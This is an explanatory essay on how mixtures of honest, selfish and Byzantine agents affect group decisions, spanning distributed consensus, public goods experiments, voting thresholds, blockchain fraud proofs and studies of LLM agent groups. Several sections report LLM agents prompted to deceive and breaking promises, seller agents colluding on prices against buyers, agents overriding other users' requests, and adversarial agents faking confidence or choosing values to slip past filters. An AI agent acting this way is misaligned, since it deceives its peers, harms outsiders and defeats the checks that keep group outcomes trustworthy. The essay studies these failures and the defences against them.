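# How mixtures of honest and dishonest agents affect collective outcomes

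## What counts as an honest agent, a dishonest agent and a good collective outcome?

A mixed population is a group in which some members tell the truth, follow the rules or cooperate, and others do not. The members may be people, computers in a network or AI programs. Computer scientists study how many faulty machines a network can contain and still agree correctly (the classical answer is fewer than a third). Economists study how free riders reduce cooperation over time, and researchers on social conventions study how small a committed minority can be and still get everyone else to adopt a new convention. All of them look for thresholds, which are the shares of one type of member at which the group's outcome changes qualitatively. A threshold from one field rarely applies in another, because the fields define bad members and good outcomes differently.

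A company might have ten software agents, each working for a different department. They vote monthly on which of two suppliers to use, and they share a monthly budget for computing time. Nine of them do what their designers intended, and of those, five prefer supplier A and four prefer supplier B. The tenth agent can send some colleagues a vote for A and the others a vote for B, so that some count six votes to four and others count a tie. It can vote properly but knowingly spread a false claim that supplier A is bankrupt. It can vote properly and tell everyone the truth, but use half the month's budget on its own department in the first week. Or it can have a bug that stops it from responding whenever a vote is due. Few people would call the bug dishonest, but the nine agents waiting for the tenth vote may be no better off than if it had been withheld deliberately.

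### Three meanings of honesty

Distributed computing is the study of how separate machines work together as one system. In this field, an agent is honest if it follows the protocol, the agreed program for which messages to send and when, whatever its motive. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024), a paper on ledgers that many computers keep jointly, counts an agent as honest if it always follows the protocol, whether it is unwilling or unable to change the code.

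In the study of communication, an agent is honest if its messages match its own beliefs or intentions. An agent that unknowingly passes on a wrong price from an outdated list is therefore honest but mistaken. In game theory, the corresponding virtue is cooperation, which means giving something up to benefit the group when the agent would gain more by shirking. Economists seldom call this honesty, but an agent's colleagues would surely call it a cheat if it drained the common budget.

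An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) gives a clear example using LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and exchanges messages. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 3 12B, with one of three private instructions: maximise your own payoff (neutral), do not deceive or exploit others (benevolent), or mislead others for your own benefit (deceptive). Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Each agent sent its partner one sentence per round. The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. The benevolent agents broke none, but they meant to cooperate in only about a third of rounds, and most of the time they defected and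 were truthful about it.

The same researchers ran a second game in which four agents chose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up the pollution that stops apples from growing. When benevolent agents harvested, they admitted it in 75% of their messages. Deceptive agents pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. These results come from one small model acting out a prompt, so they are weak evidence of how often AI agents lie, but they do show that truthfulness and cooperation need to be measured separately.

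Following the protocol does not guarantee cooperation either. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a step in a standard protocol where a computer should normally forward a signed request to the others. To keep the system from freezing, the protocol also allows the computer to send a signed notice that it has timed out. A self-interested computer can avoid the work of forwarding requests by sending this notice every time. The group then makes no progress, but because the computer has sent only permitted messages, the others cannot easily prove that it did anything improper.

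Even agents that are honest in every sense can make the wrong decision as a group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts each known to only one agent pointed decisively to the right one. A lone agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of the best model, Mythos 5, voted for the right option in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. Groups went wrong without anyone lying, because members failed to press what only they knew or gave way to the apparent consensus.

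### A social dilemma with numbers

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. For larger groups economists mostly use the public goods game. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave each of four players 20 tokens to keep or to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every player, the giver included. If a player contributes g and the whole group contributes G, that player earns

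20 − g + 0.4 × G.

A contributed token therefore costs its giver 0.6 and brings the other three 1.2 between them. If all four put in everything, each earns 32. If one keeps everything while the other three contribute, the free rider earns 44 and the others 24, as *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* works out for the same game. The formula gives the remaining cases:

| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
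|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Whatever the others do, a player who stops contributing gains 12 tokens and each of the other three loses 8. A single free rider lowers the total only from 128 to 116, but the loss is larger if the other players react.

Fischbacher and colleagues asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20 tokens. Their answers could determine real payments. Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, though most of them gave less than the others' average. Only four of the 44 students matched it exactly. Thirteen would contribute nothing, whatever the others gave, and six raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them.

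Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the measurement with 140 students and found 55% conditional cooperators and 23% free riders. They also had the same students play ten rounds in groups reshuffled each round, and contributions fell in all six sessions. They attribute the decline to people contributing slightly less than others do, and in their simulations contributions fell even in a population with no free riders. The mix of types looks robust. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent.

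### Types of agent

Dividing members into honest and dishonest is inadequate because a conditional cooperator contributes in one group and withholds in another. Six types cover most of what researchers model.

An honest agent keeps to the rules, reports truthfully or cooperates, even when this leaves it worse off. A selfish agent does so only when it benefits. A conditional cooperator does so if enough others do. A committed agent always promotes the same position, like a speaker who uses a new word whatever anyone else says. It may be sincere, and it may be right. It has influence because others can move towards its position while it never moves towards theirs. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including telling different members different things. Designers who plan for such agents assume that an adversary coordinates them to do as much damage as possible. A merely faulty agent has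 crashed or has the wrong settings, and has no aim.

Computer scientists usually count agents that are faulty but not malicious as Byzantine, reasoning that a system able to survive the worst behaviour will also survive a bug. But a group that copes well with random breakdowns may still fail against an opponent who chooses when and whom to attack.

Aiyer and colleagues made an early attempt to cover several types of agent in one theory. They wanted to know how, say, 500 students in a dormitory could back up their files on one another's computers with nobody in charge of the machines. Byzantine theory treats every deviation from the protocol as a fault and requires a limit on the number of faults, but here every student might gain by cheating on storage. Theories of self-interest could fail if a single broken machine behaved irrationally. The researchers therefore defined three classes of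 node, where a node is one computer in the network. Altruistic nodes follow the protocol exactly. Rational nodes depart from it if and only if doing so increases their net benefit. Byzantine nodes depart from it for any reason, such as a malfunction or an owner who values doing harm. The model is called BAR, after the initials of the three classes.

The design aimed to protect every node that was not Byzantine, including selfish ones. It did not assume that any node was altruistic. Of n nodes, at most (n − 2)/3 could be Byzantine, or 166 in a group of 500 students, and all the others could be selfish. To give selfish nodes an incentive to cooperate, nodes refused service to a neighbour that failed to answer and imposed extra work on one that answered late. Where the rules allowed a choice of two messages, the designers made sure that the unhelpful one took no less work to send.

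The model relies heavily on the assumptions that a trusted authority decides who can join and that selfish nodes do not collude. It counts colluders as Byzantine, so selfish nodes that cheat together count towards the number of Byzantine nodes the system can tolerate. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (2019) accepts that closed systems with strong identities can sometimes work without honest members, but argues that systems anyone can join cannot generally be secure if every participant is either Byzantine or rational.

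The three classes also leave gaps. A conditional cooperator who stops contributing out of resentment, at a cost to himself, is neither altruistic nor rational in the model's sense, so the definitions would strictly make him Byzantine. That label seems a poor description of conditional cooperators, who made up half the students in Zurich.

### What counts as a good result

When a group has to decide something, agreeing correctly is different from agreeing at all. Computer scientists call the first safety, meaning that the members never settle on conflicting results, and the second liveness, meaning that they eventually settle on something. A group that never decides has safety but not liveness. In the company of ten, the agent that sends out two different votes threatens safety, and the agent that falls silent threatens liveness. "Correct" in this literature usually means consistent and in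 line with the members' inputs, which is weaker than true. Anthropic's groups of four, for example, could reach a clear majority for the wrong candidate.

Where members have interests at stake, the measure is welfare, the sum of gains and losses over everyone affected, including people outside the group. Anthropic also put between three and eight seller agents into a market, each with the same wholesale cost and a private channel to the others, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The sellers cooperated well with each other, but their agreement harmed the buyers, who were not part of it. Such a harm to outsiders is called an externality, and a study that added up only the sellers' profits would miss it and count the outcome as a success.

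A group's total can also rise while some of its members lose. In the apple game of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, one deceptive agent played with three benevolent ones. Allowing messages raised the group's total from 10.18 to 11.27 apples per round, but the benevolent agents' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. The deceptive agent therefore gained more than the group as a whole did.

Some questions, such as which of two words to use for a thing, have no right answer in advance. For these, the outcome of interest is which convention prevails. Agents can converge without anyone pushing them to. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game together gave their separate code branches the same name.

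The last outcome is collapse, when activity stops or a shared resource runs out. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. Each agent was trying to get its own work done, and again none of them had to lie.

### Why the mix matters for AI agents

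Agents built by different companies and working for different people now interact in ordinary products. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents fill one shopping cart, and Slack channels where Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot work with the same team. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) notes that common communication standards make it easier for agents to interact, and that most safety methods were designed for a single system, although harmful collective behaviour may not be predictable from the properties of individual agents.

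*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues for studying populations of agents because developers test AI systems in isolation, and even an agent that serves its owner faithfully can come into conflict with another if their owners want different things. The report divides group failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete). In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson found that the system cards developers publish about their models' abilities and safety still contained almost no evaluations of groups.

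The experiments of Paliskara and colleagues resemble the company of ten. Simulated users gave everyday tasks to agents that had to share a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four test environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests and made unsupported claims about other people. But because the experiments compare many agents with one, they don't show how much of the loss came from bad conduct and how much from the difficulty of coordinating. Separating the two requires experiments that keep the group size fixed and vary the shares of honest and dishonest agents.

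## How many dishonest members can a group have and still agree correctly?

Voting is the simplest setting for varying the share of dishonest members while holding everything else fixed. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of them right. Honest voters vote for what they believe, even when they are mistaken, and each backs the right option with probability p, independently of the others. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves the old result that if all voters are honest and p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

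Now replace f of the n voters with saboteurs who know the right answer and always vote against it. The honest voters cast p(n − f) correct votes on average, and the right option needs more than n/2 to win. Large groups stay close to their average, so a large group decides correctly only while

f/n < 1 − 1/(2p).

If honest voters never err, the group decides correctly as long as fewer than half its members are saboteurs. If honest voters are right with probability p = 0.7, the threshold falls to 28.6%. In a large group, accuracy drops abruptly near the threshold. With 1,001 voters and the same p, the group is right about 98% of the time with 250 saboteurs and about 2% of the time with 320. In a small group the decline is gradual, as the exact probabilities for 11 voters show.

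| Saboteurs among 11 voters | Majority right, p = 0.6 | Majority right, p = 0.7 | Majority right, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 92% | over 99% |
| 1 | 63% | 85% | over 99% |
| 2 | 48% | 73% | 99% |
| 3 | 32% | 55% | 96% |
| 4 | 16% | 33% | 85% |
| Threshold share in a large group | 17% | 29% | 44% |

At p = 0.7, a group of eleven loses the benefit of voting before it reaches the threshold. With three saboteurs, just under the threshold, the majority is right only 55% of the time, while an honest member deciding alone is right 70% of the time. With two saboteurs, the majority is right 73% of the time, only three points better than a lone honest member.

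Members who are merely unreliable do far less harm than dishonest ones. *More, better or different?* (2024) states the jury theorem for voters of unequal ability in terms of their average competence. A saboteur has a competence of zero and can pull that average below one half. A voter who tosses a coin has a competence of 0.5, and so can only dilute the honest voters' advantage by moving the average toward one half.

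Saboteurs who don't know the right answer can be almost as dangerous as those who do. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, analysed votes in which a majority and a minority want opposite things and nobody knows the facts. In their example, residents vote on a housing tax that may raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax only if it raises rents, tenants only if it lowers them, and each resident has just a hunch about the effect. If the tenants are in the minority and vote on their hunches, they lose. They do better by ignoring their hunches and all voting the same way, which wins whenever the landlords would reject that option if they knew the truth. When hunches are right with probability p whichever way rents go, this works once the minority's share reaches 1 − 1/(2p), the same threshold as for saboteurs who know the right answer.

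Lopsided evidence lowers the threshold. Suppose 75% of residents would expect higher rents if rents were going to rise, and 50% would expect them if rents were going to fall. The landlords' best strategy then gives the correct side 60% of their votes in either case, and a minority of one sixth is enough to spoil the vote. If the minority is larger, the voting never settles, because each side keeps gaining by changing its strategy in response to the other.

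Changing how votes are counted helps little. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) considers an adversary who can alter a fixed number of votes after they are cast. Among two-candidate rules that make each candidate the winner in half of the possible vote combinations, majority rule gives this adversary the fewest chances to change the result. However, Deng and colleagues found a mechanism, built on truthful reports, that tolerates a larger minority in some cases, and they proved that no mechanism can do better under mild assumptions.

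### Three generals and one traitor

Majority rule requires everyone to count the same votes. In the company of ten, one agent sent two different votes to its colleagues, so they could all count correctly and still reach different results.

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) worked out when a network of computers can agree even though some of them are faulty. Every working computer must end up with the same list of everyone's values, and the list must show the true value for each working computer. The entry for a faulty computer can be anything, as long as it is the same on every list. Honest computers here are those that follow the protocol, and faulty ones are Byzantine, meaning that they can behave arbitrarily. According to Lamport's later note on the paper, people had generally assumed that a group of three computers could tolerate one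 faulty member. The paper proved that it takes four and that, in general, tolerating f faulty computers requires a total of at least 3f + 1.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recasts the result as a story. A commanding general sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

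Three generals cannot guarantee correct agreement if one is a traitor. In the first case, a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that his order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must still attack, because his commander is loyal. In the second case, the commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully reports his order to the first. The first lieutenant receives the same two messages in both cases, so he cannot tell them apart and must attack again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must follow his direct order to retreat, even though the first reports an order to attack. The two loyal lieutenants have then obeyed different orders.

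Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind, which have also been used to "prove" false results. The 1980 paper gives a rigorous proof, which holds even if the generals can exchange messages indefinitely. The result extends to larger armies because a solution for nine generals with three traitors would also give a solution for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible. Each of the three would simply play the parts of three of the nine.

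With four generals, the loyal ones can agree even if one general is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each then follows the majority of the three versions he holds. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant holds at least two true versions and so follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor, he can send three different orders, but the lieutenants are all loyal and pass on what they received. All three then hold the same versions and make the same decision, retreating by default if there is no majority.

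With more traitors, the generals have to cross-check reports of reports. The procedure takes f + 1 rounds to handle up to f traitors, and the number of messages grows quickly. For ten generals with up to three traitors, a single order takes four rounds and 3,609 messages. The company of ten could use the simpler two-round version, with each agent taking a turn as commander to announce its own vote. The nine well-behaved agents would then all record the same vote for the tenth, so they would all get the same count, either six to four or a tie.

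### What the theorem covers

The guarantee holds however the traitors behave, even if they coordinate their lies perfectly, but it covers only consistency, not whether the original information is correct. In an example from Lamport and colleagues, a faulty radar can give every computer in a missile defence system the same meaningless reading, so the system also needs several radars.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" argues that a few traitors cannot push the loyal generals into a bad plan. If the generals vote, traitors can swing the outcome only when the loyal ones are almost evenly divided, and then neither plan could count as bad. This argument holds when the generals differ in opinion, but it fails when voters are trying to establish a fact, because one answer is wrong however evenly they are divided. Under the theorem, ten agents can tolerate three traitors. Suppose the seven honest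 agents are each right with probability 0.7, independently of one another, and the traitors always vote for the wrong answer. The honest agents will agree on how everyone voted, but the right answer will win only 33% of the time. The vote will be tied 32% of the time, and the wrong answer will win the other 35%.

The theorem also depends on the network. Every message must arrive unaltered, and the receiver must know who sent it and notice when an expected message doesn't arrive. The designers also need an upper limit on the number of traitors. In the basic version, every general can reach every other directly. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states that where links are missing, f must also be less than half the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut the network in two.

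Lamport and colleagues prove that if generals must sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. In the three-general story, the treacherous commander succeeds because neither lieutenant can prove what he was told. If the commander has to sign his orders, the lieutenants can show each other the two contradictory orders he signed. Both then know that he is the traitor, and both fall back on the same default. This is an early example of a proof that lets a single honest agent expose a fault. A traitor can still lie about his own observations or refuse to pass messages on, but he can't alter anyone else's message unnoticed.

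Lamport's note gives a stricter figure for signed messages, 2f + 1 computers for f faults. The two results are consistent if the computers must produce an output by majority vote, because the working computers must then outnumber the faulty ones, however well they agree among themselves. He also regrets that engineers kept using 3f + 1 computers because they thought digital signatures were too expensive. Random faults are not deliberate forgeries, so a much simpler code is enough to guard against them.

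### Language models that try to agree

These theorems apply to agents that follow a fixed procedure exactly. An LLM agent decides anew what to send each time, so researchers have to measure how it behaves in a group.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave LLM agents an agreement task with nothing at stake. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the honest agents had to agree on one of their starting numbers. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents ran on two sizes of Alibaba's openly available Qwen3 model, in groups of 4, 8 or 16.

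Only 41.6% of the runs without any adversary ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the model with 14 billion parameters and 15.8% for the model with 8 billion. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen, and many runs timed out.

The researchers also varied what they told the agents. One set of instructions warned that malicious agents might be present, although none were. The other assured the agents that everyone was honest and told them to trust one another. The larger model reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs with the warning. With the reassurance, it did so in 75.4% of runs and took about half as long. Neutral instructions might have given a result anywhere in between, so the difference can't be attributed to the warning alone.

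Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four Byzantine agents into a group with eight honest ones, all on the larger model, and ran each combination 25 times. Even one adversary sharply reduced the rate of valid agreement. Most failed runs reached the time limit without a decision, and the honest agents rarely settled on a corrupted value, so the adversaries damaged liveness far more than safety.

The design partly explains this pattern. The researchers told the Byzantine agents to prevent agreement and advised them that voting to continue was usually best, so none of them was trying to steer the group towards a particular number. The stopping rule also gave them nearly a veto. With three or four Byzantine agents in the group, a two-thirds majority takes eight votes, so if they all voted to continue, a single hesitant honest agent could keep the run going. Honest agents had some reason to hesitate,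 because their general instructions required all agents to propose the same number, which a saboteur will not do, although the voting instructions added that malicious agents might never agree. A different stopping rule, or adversaries promoting a particular number, might have produced fewer timeouts and more corrupted decisions.

In other ways the task was easier than the generals' problem. Each Byzantine agent had to send the same message to everyone, and only the groups with four adversaries were too small to satisfy n ≥ 3f + 1. The failures do not contradict the theorem because, as Anand and Pappas explain, it establishes that a suitable procedure exists, and the prompted models weren't running one.

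In one experiment, fifteen honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had to settle on any common number between 0 and 50 while a growing number of adversaries pulled them towards the two ends of the range. In theory, fifteen honest agents can still agree when there are up to seven adversaries. In practice, agreement often failed with far fewer. In one batch of ten runs per setting, the agents agreed in one run when there were two adversaries and in three runs when there were four.

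Anand and Pappas then added a filter from classical control theory. Before an agent sees the proposals, the software sorts them and removes the f highest and the f lowest. If there are no more than f adversaries, every remaining number lies within the range of the honest proposals. With this filter, the agents agreed in almost every run. The exact number of adversaries did not have to be known in advance, since removing six numbers from each end produced 100% agreement whether there were four adversaries, two or none. Without the filter, groups with no adversaries had agreed in only 60% of runs, so part of the gain must come from giving the agents a narrower range of numbers to look at.

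The filter worked even with more adversaries than the theoretical limit of seven, because these adversaries proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that adversaries could evade it by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers. In a second network, where not every agent could reach every other, the agents already did well without the filter, and it added little.

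Both studies used small models. Stronger models would probably run out of time less often, given the gap between the two sizes of Qwen3. But the filter brought a weak model close to perfect agreement without improving the model itself.

### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven LLM agents, six of them malicious, correctly answered 70% to 90% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, depending on which agents could communicate with each other. The theorem allows only two traitors in a group of seven.

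In this paper, "malicious" meant less capable. The six malicious agents followed the rules and were not trying to deceive anyone. The appendices show that the honest agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the malicious ones on the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and that all seven received the same instruction to be a helpful assistant. In a further set of tests, the malicious agents ran on Llama 3 and the honest one on Llama 3.1.

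In mathematics, between 63% and 71% of the seven agents' answers were correct before any discussion. Even if the strong agent never made a mistake, the six weaker agents must have been right at least 57% of the time on average, and an ordinary majority vote among such agents would often succeed. The researchers used ten questions per subject, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak models tended to get them wrong.

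In the method that Zheng and colleagues then proposed, each agent attaches a confidence score to its answer and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then takes the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties, so one confident agent can prevail over six. In the most successful version, the score comes from a classifier trained to use a model's internal activity to judge whether its answer is correct. With this version, the group answered every question correctly in every network layout, although only one agent in seven had been right at the start. This works well for finding the competent member of a group, but it relies on every member supplying genuine readings of its internal activity, which a saboteur that controls its own computer has no reason to do.

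Mathematics might also be a favourable subject because an agent can check a worked solution instead of counting who agrees with it, which is harder to do with a judgement about what is appropriate. Some results fit this explanation. When the agents stated their own confidence, the groups got 90% to 100% of the mathematics problems right but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions. The safety questions were mostly harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, and the right response was to help. However, 59% to 70% of the agents' first answers were already correct in mathematics, against 17% to 31% on the safety questions. That difference alone could account for much of the gap, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

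### Separating weak agents from hostile ones

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) splits the "malicious" category in two. Its typical group had four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one adversary. The adversary passed on poor answers from a weak model and claimed complete confidence in them.

That one false claim was enough to make Zheng and colleagues' method fail. On 100 fairly hard mathematics problems, the strong agents' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50%, depending on the network. Accuracy fell further on a set of problems from HMMT, a mathematics tournament for American high-school students, where four agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries. All four agents had the right answer to every problem before the discussion, but afterwards a majority of them were right on only 10% of the problems.

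In Lee and colleagues' alternative, each agent scores its own answer and those of its neighbours. Of the answers it rates below its own, it discards the lowest, up to the number of bad neighbours the system is meant to withstand. It then revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds. An adversary gains nothing by claiming high confidence, because the agents don't use that claim. With this method, the honest majority was right 93.3% of the time on the tournament problems.

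The results are more modest when compared with an agent working alone. On the 100 mathematics problems, the strong agents finished at 77–80%, roughly where they had started, so the discussion made little difference to them. The weak agents benefited, and in a larger test with openly available models their accuracy rose from 42–44% to 55–60%. For a group of seven, the procedure takes 91 model calls per question. That is a lot of computation if a strong agent is available and everyone knows which one it is, but the procedure is useful because usually nobody knows which agent is strong.

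The method also worked on commonsense questions, where the strong agents' accuracy fell only from about 83% to between 78% and 82%. This suggests that an agent can judge its neighbours usefully even when it has no calculation to repeat. It may also mean that the agents mostly kept their own answers, as the procedure allows. Lee and colleagues warn that a wrong and overconfident agent will give its correct neighbours low scores and discard their answers. They tested only one kind of adversary, and the strong honest agents always made up more than half of the group.

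Another approach uses separate agents to score the answers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system in which workers answer a question independently and evaluators score every answer on several criteria. The system combines the scores for each answer using their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A dishonest minority of evaluators cannot move this point far. In the study, dishonest workers altered figures and inserted advertisements into their answers, and dishonest evaluators gave those answers full marks and the honest ones zero.

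Jo and Park require more than half of the agents to be honest, rather than more than two thirds. The lower threshold is enough partly because their agents sign their messages and the network delivers them within a known time. Lee and colleagues object that the median becomes unreliable when honest evaluators disagree widely. Jo and Park's design also moves much of the responsibility for a correct result from the workers, which answer, to the evaluators, which judge the answers. Competent, honest evaluators could in principle pick out a single good answer from many bad ones, although Jo and Park also assume that most workers are honest.

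## When is one honest agent enough?

One honest agent can be enough when it finds a fault and can prove it to the rest of the group. In a vote, that agent would count for only one vote, however good its evidence. But in the signed version of the Byzantine generals problem, two conflicting orders signed by the commander prove his treachery to anyone who sees them, no matter how many others deny it. The unsigned version requires a two-thirds majority of honest generals.

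The required share of honest agents falls because the check accepts true accusations and rejects false ones. No number of liars can produce a valid proof that a correct result is wrong, so the others can listen to every accuser without having to trust any of them.

### How a fraud proof works

Blockchain designers rely heavily on this idea. A blockchain is a shared ledger to which computers add transactions in batches called blocks. Full nodes download every block and check every transaction. Phones and other small devices run light clients, which download only a short header for each block and traditionally depend on most block producers being honest. If most are dishonest, they can create money out of nothing and the light clients won't detect it. *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) describes a system that removes this dependence. A light client accepts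 a block unless a full node sends it a short proof that the block breaks the rules.

The header contains two fingerprints, one of the block's contents and one of the resulting account balances. A fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data behind it. The producer must also include fingerprints of the balances at regular points within the block. Suppose a block has 1,000 transactions with a fingerprint after every ten, and the producer gives itself extra money somewhere between transactions 51 and 60.

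1. An honest full node recalculates the whole block and finds that its balances after transaction 60 do not match the producer's fingerprint.
2. It sends the light client those ten transactions, the fingerprints before and after them, the balances they affect, and a few codes that tie all of this to the header.
3. The client confirms that the pieces belong to the block, applies the ten transactions and compares the result with the producer's fingerprint.
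4. If the two differ, the client rejects the block permanently. If they match, it ignores the accusation.

The client has processed ten transactions instead of 1,000, and it never had to decide whether the full node was honest.

The idea predates blockchains, and *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces it to work by Feige and colleagues, beginning in 1988, on a weak verifier that questions two or more powerful parties, one of them honest. If two parties disagree about a calculation of a million steps, the verifier can ask for their results at the halfway point, keep the half in which they first diverge, and repeat. After about 20 rounds, only one step remains, which the verifier can check itself. According to *Refereed Learning*, protocols with competing parties are simpler and much more efficient than protocols for checking a single untrusted party.

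Fraud proofs protect light clients only against invalid transactions. Someone could still spend the same coins twice by getting the producers to replace part of the ledger, and Al-Bassam and colleagues acknowledge that preventing this requires an honest majority. Both versions of the ledger can follow every rule, so a full node has no violation to prove.

### What the lone checker needs

One honest checker can protect everyone only if it has access to the data, a check that others have the resources to repeat, a channel that nobody can block, time to object and a reason to keep watching.

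A dishonest producer can attack the first of these by publishing a block's header but withholding its contents. Hiding a few bytes is enough to conceal an invalid transaction, so a client that requested a few random pieces would probably miss the gap. Al-Bassam and colleagues therefore require producers to expand each block with an error-correcting code, which lets anyone rebuild missing pieces from the others. To make any piece unrecoverable, a producer must now withhold more than a quarter of the expanded block, and a client that requests 16 random pieces will miss the gap only about 1% of the time. However, the clients must together collect enough pieces to rebuild the block, and a producer that answers requests selectively can still fool the first few clients. The system therefore needs one honest full node and enough honest light clients.

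An honest node's warning may not reach a client if attackers control all of the client's connections. Al-Bassam and colleagues assume that every light client is connected to at least one honest full node and that messages arrive within a known maximum time. Optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from a main blockchain such as Ethereum and post the results there, rely on the main chain to carry objections. A dishonest majority on the main chain could censor those objections, so the rollup's single honest checker depends on an honest majority there.

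Giving honest agents time to object delays everyone, and *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual challenge period for a rollup at one week. One honest agent is also enough only if it can afford to take part. Attackers can use the dispute process to exhaust an honest checker by registering many identities and making many false claims. *Dave* (2024) presents a dispute procedure designed to make this attack impractically expensive. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* says that anyone should ideally be able to secure a rollup from a laptop, but argues that three designs meant to be open to all have weaknesses. On the rollup Arbitrum, a validator must lock up at least 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to post a competing result.

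The hardest requirement to meet may be that someone has a reason to keep checking. Suppose that checking a result costs c, catching a fraud pays B, and a fraction q of results are fraudulent. A selfish agent will check only if qB is greater than c. But if checking deters fraud, q falls towards zero and checking is no longer worth its cost. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma. Honest agents who check regardless of pay would solve it, and they need not be numerous or reliable. If each of 20 agents independently has a 10% chance of checking a given result, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will. If all 20 assume that someone else is checking, nobody will. *Looking for Attention* (2025) makes the same point about rollups, whose defence depends on at least one honest validator being attentive and motivated enough to start a dispute.

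One remedy is to pay nodes for doing the calculation, even if they find nothing wrong. The difficulty is that one operator can do the calculation once and claim the payment under many names. Anchuri and colleagues modelled this for operators who want to maximise their income. If the total reward does not fall as more identities join, a stable outcome with one identity per operator is possible only if the number of operators is no more than

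1 + 2d/c,

where c is now the cost of running a node and d is the cost of adding another identity. When extra identities are cheap, existing operators collect the reward and newcomers stay away. With the default settings on Arbitrum One, the limit was two operators. Requiring each identity to prove that it knew a record 16 times as long raised the limit to 29, and a reward that shrinks beyond a target number of identities could support 30 without the extra work. These payments buy independent calculations. They do not ensure that any of the operators would object to a fraud, although a larger pool makes it more likely that one would.

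### Computing on private inputs

A full node can prove fraud because it can see the data. Sometimes a group's members want a joint result without showing one another their inputs, as when ten companies want to know the average salary across all of them. Secure multi-party computation is the study of how to do this when some parties may cheat in any way. Protocol designers want privacy (nobody learns more than the result), correctness (nobody accepts a wrong result), guaranteed delivery (honest parties always get the result) and fairness (cheaters cannot get the result while denying it to honest parties).

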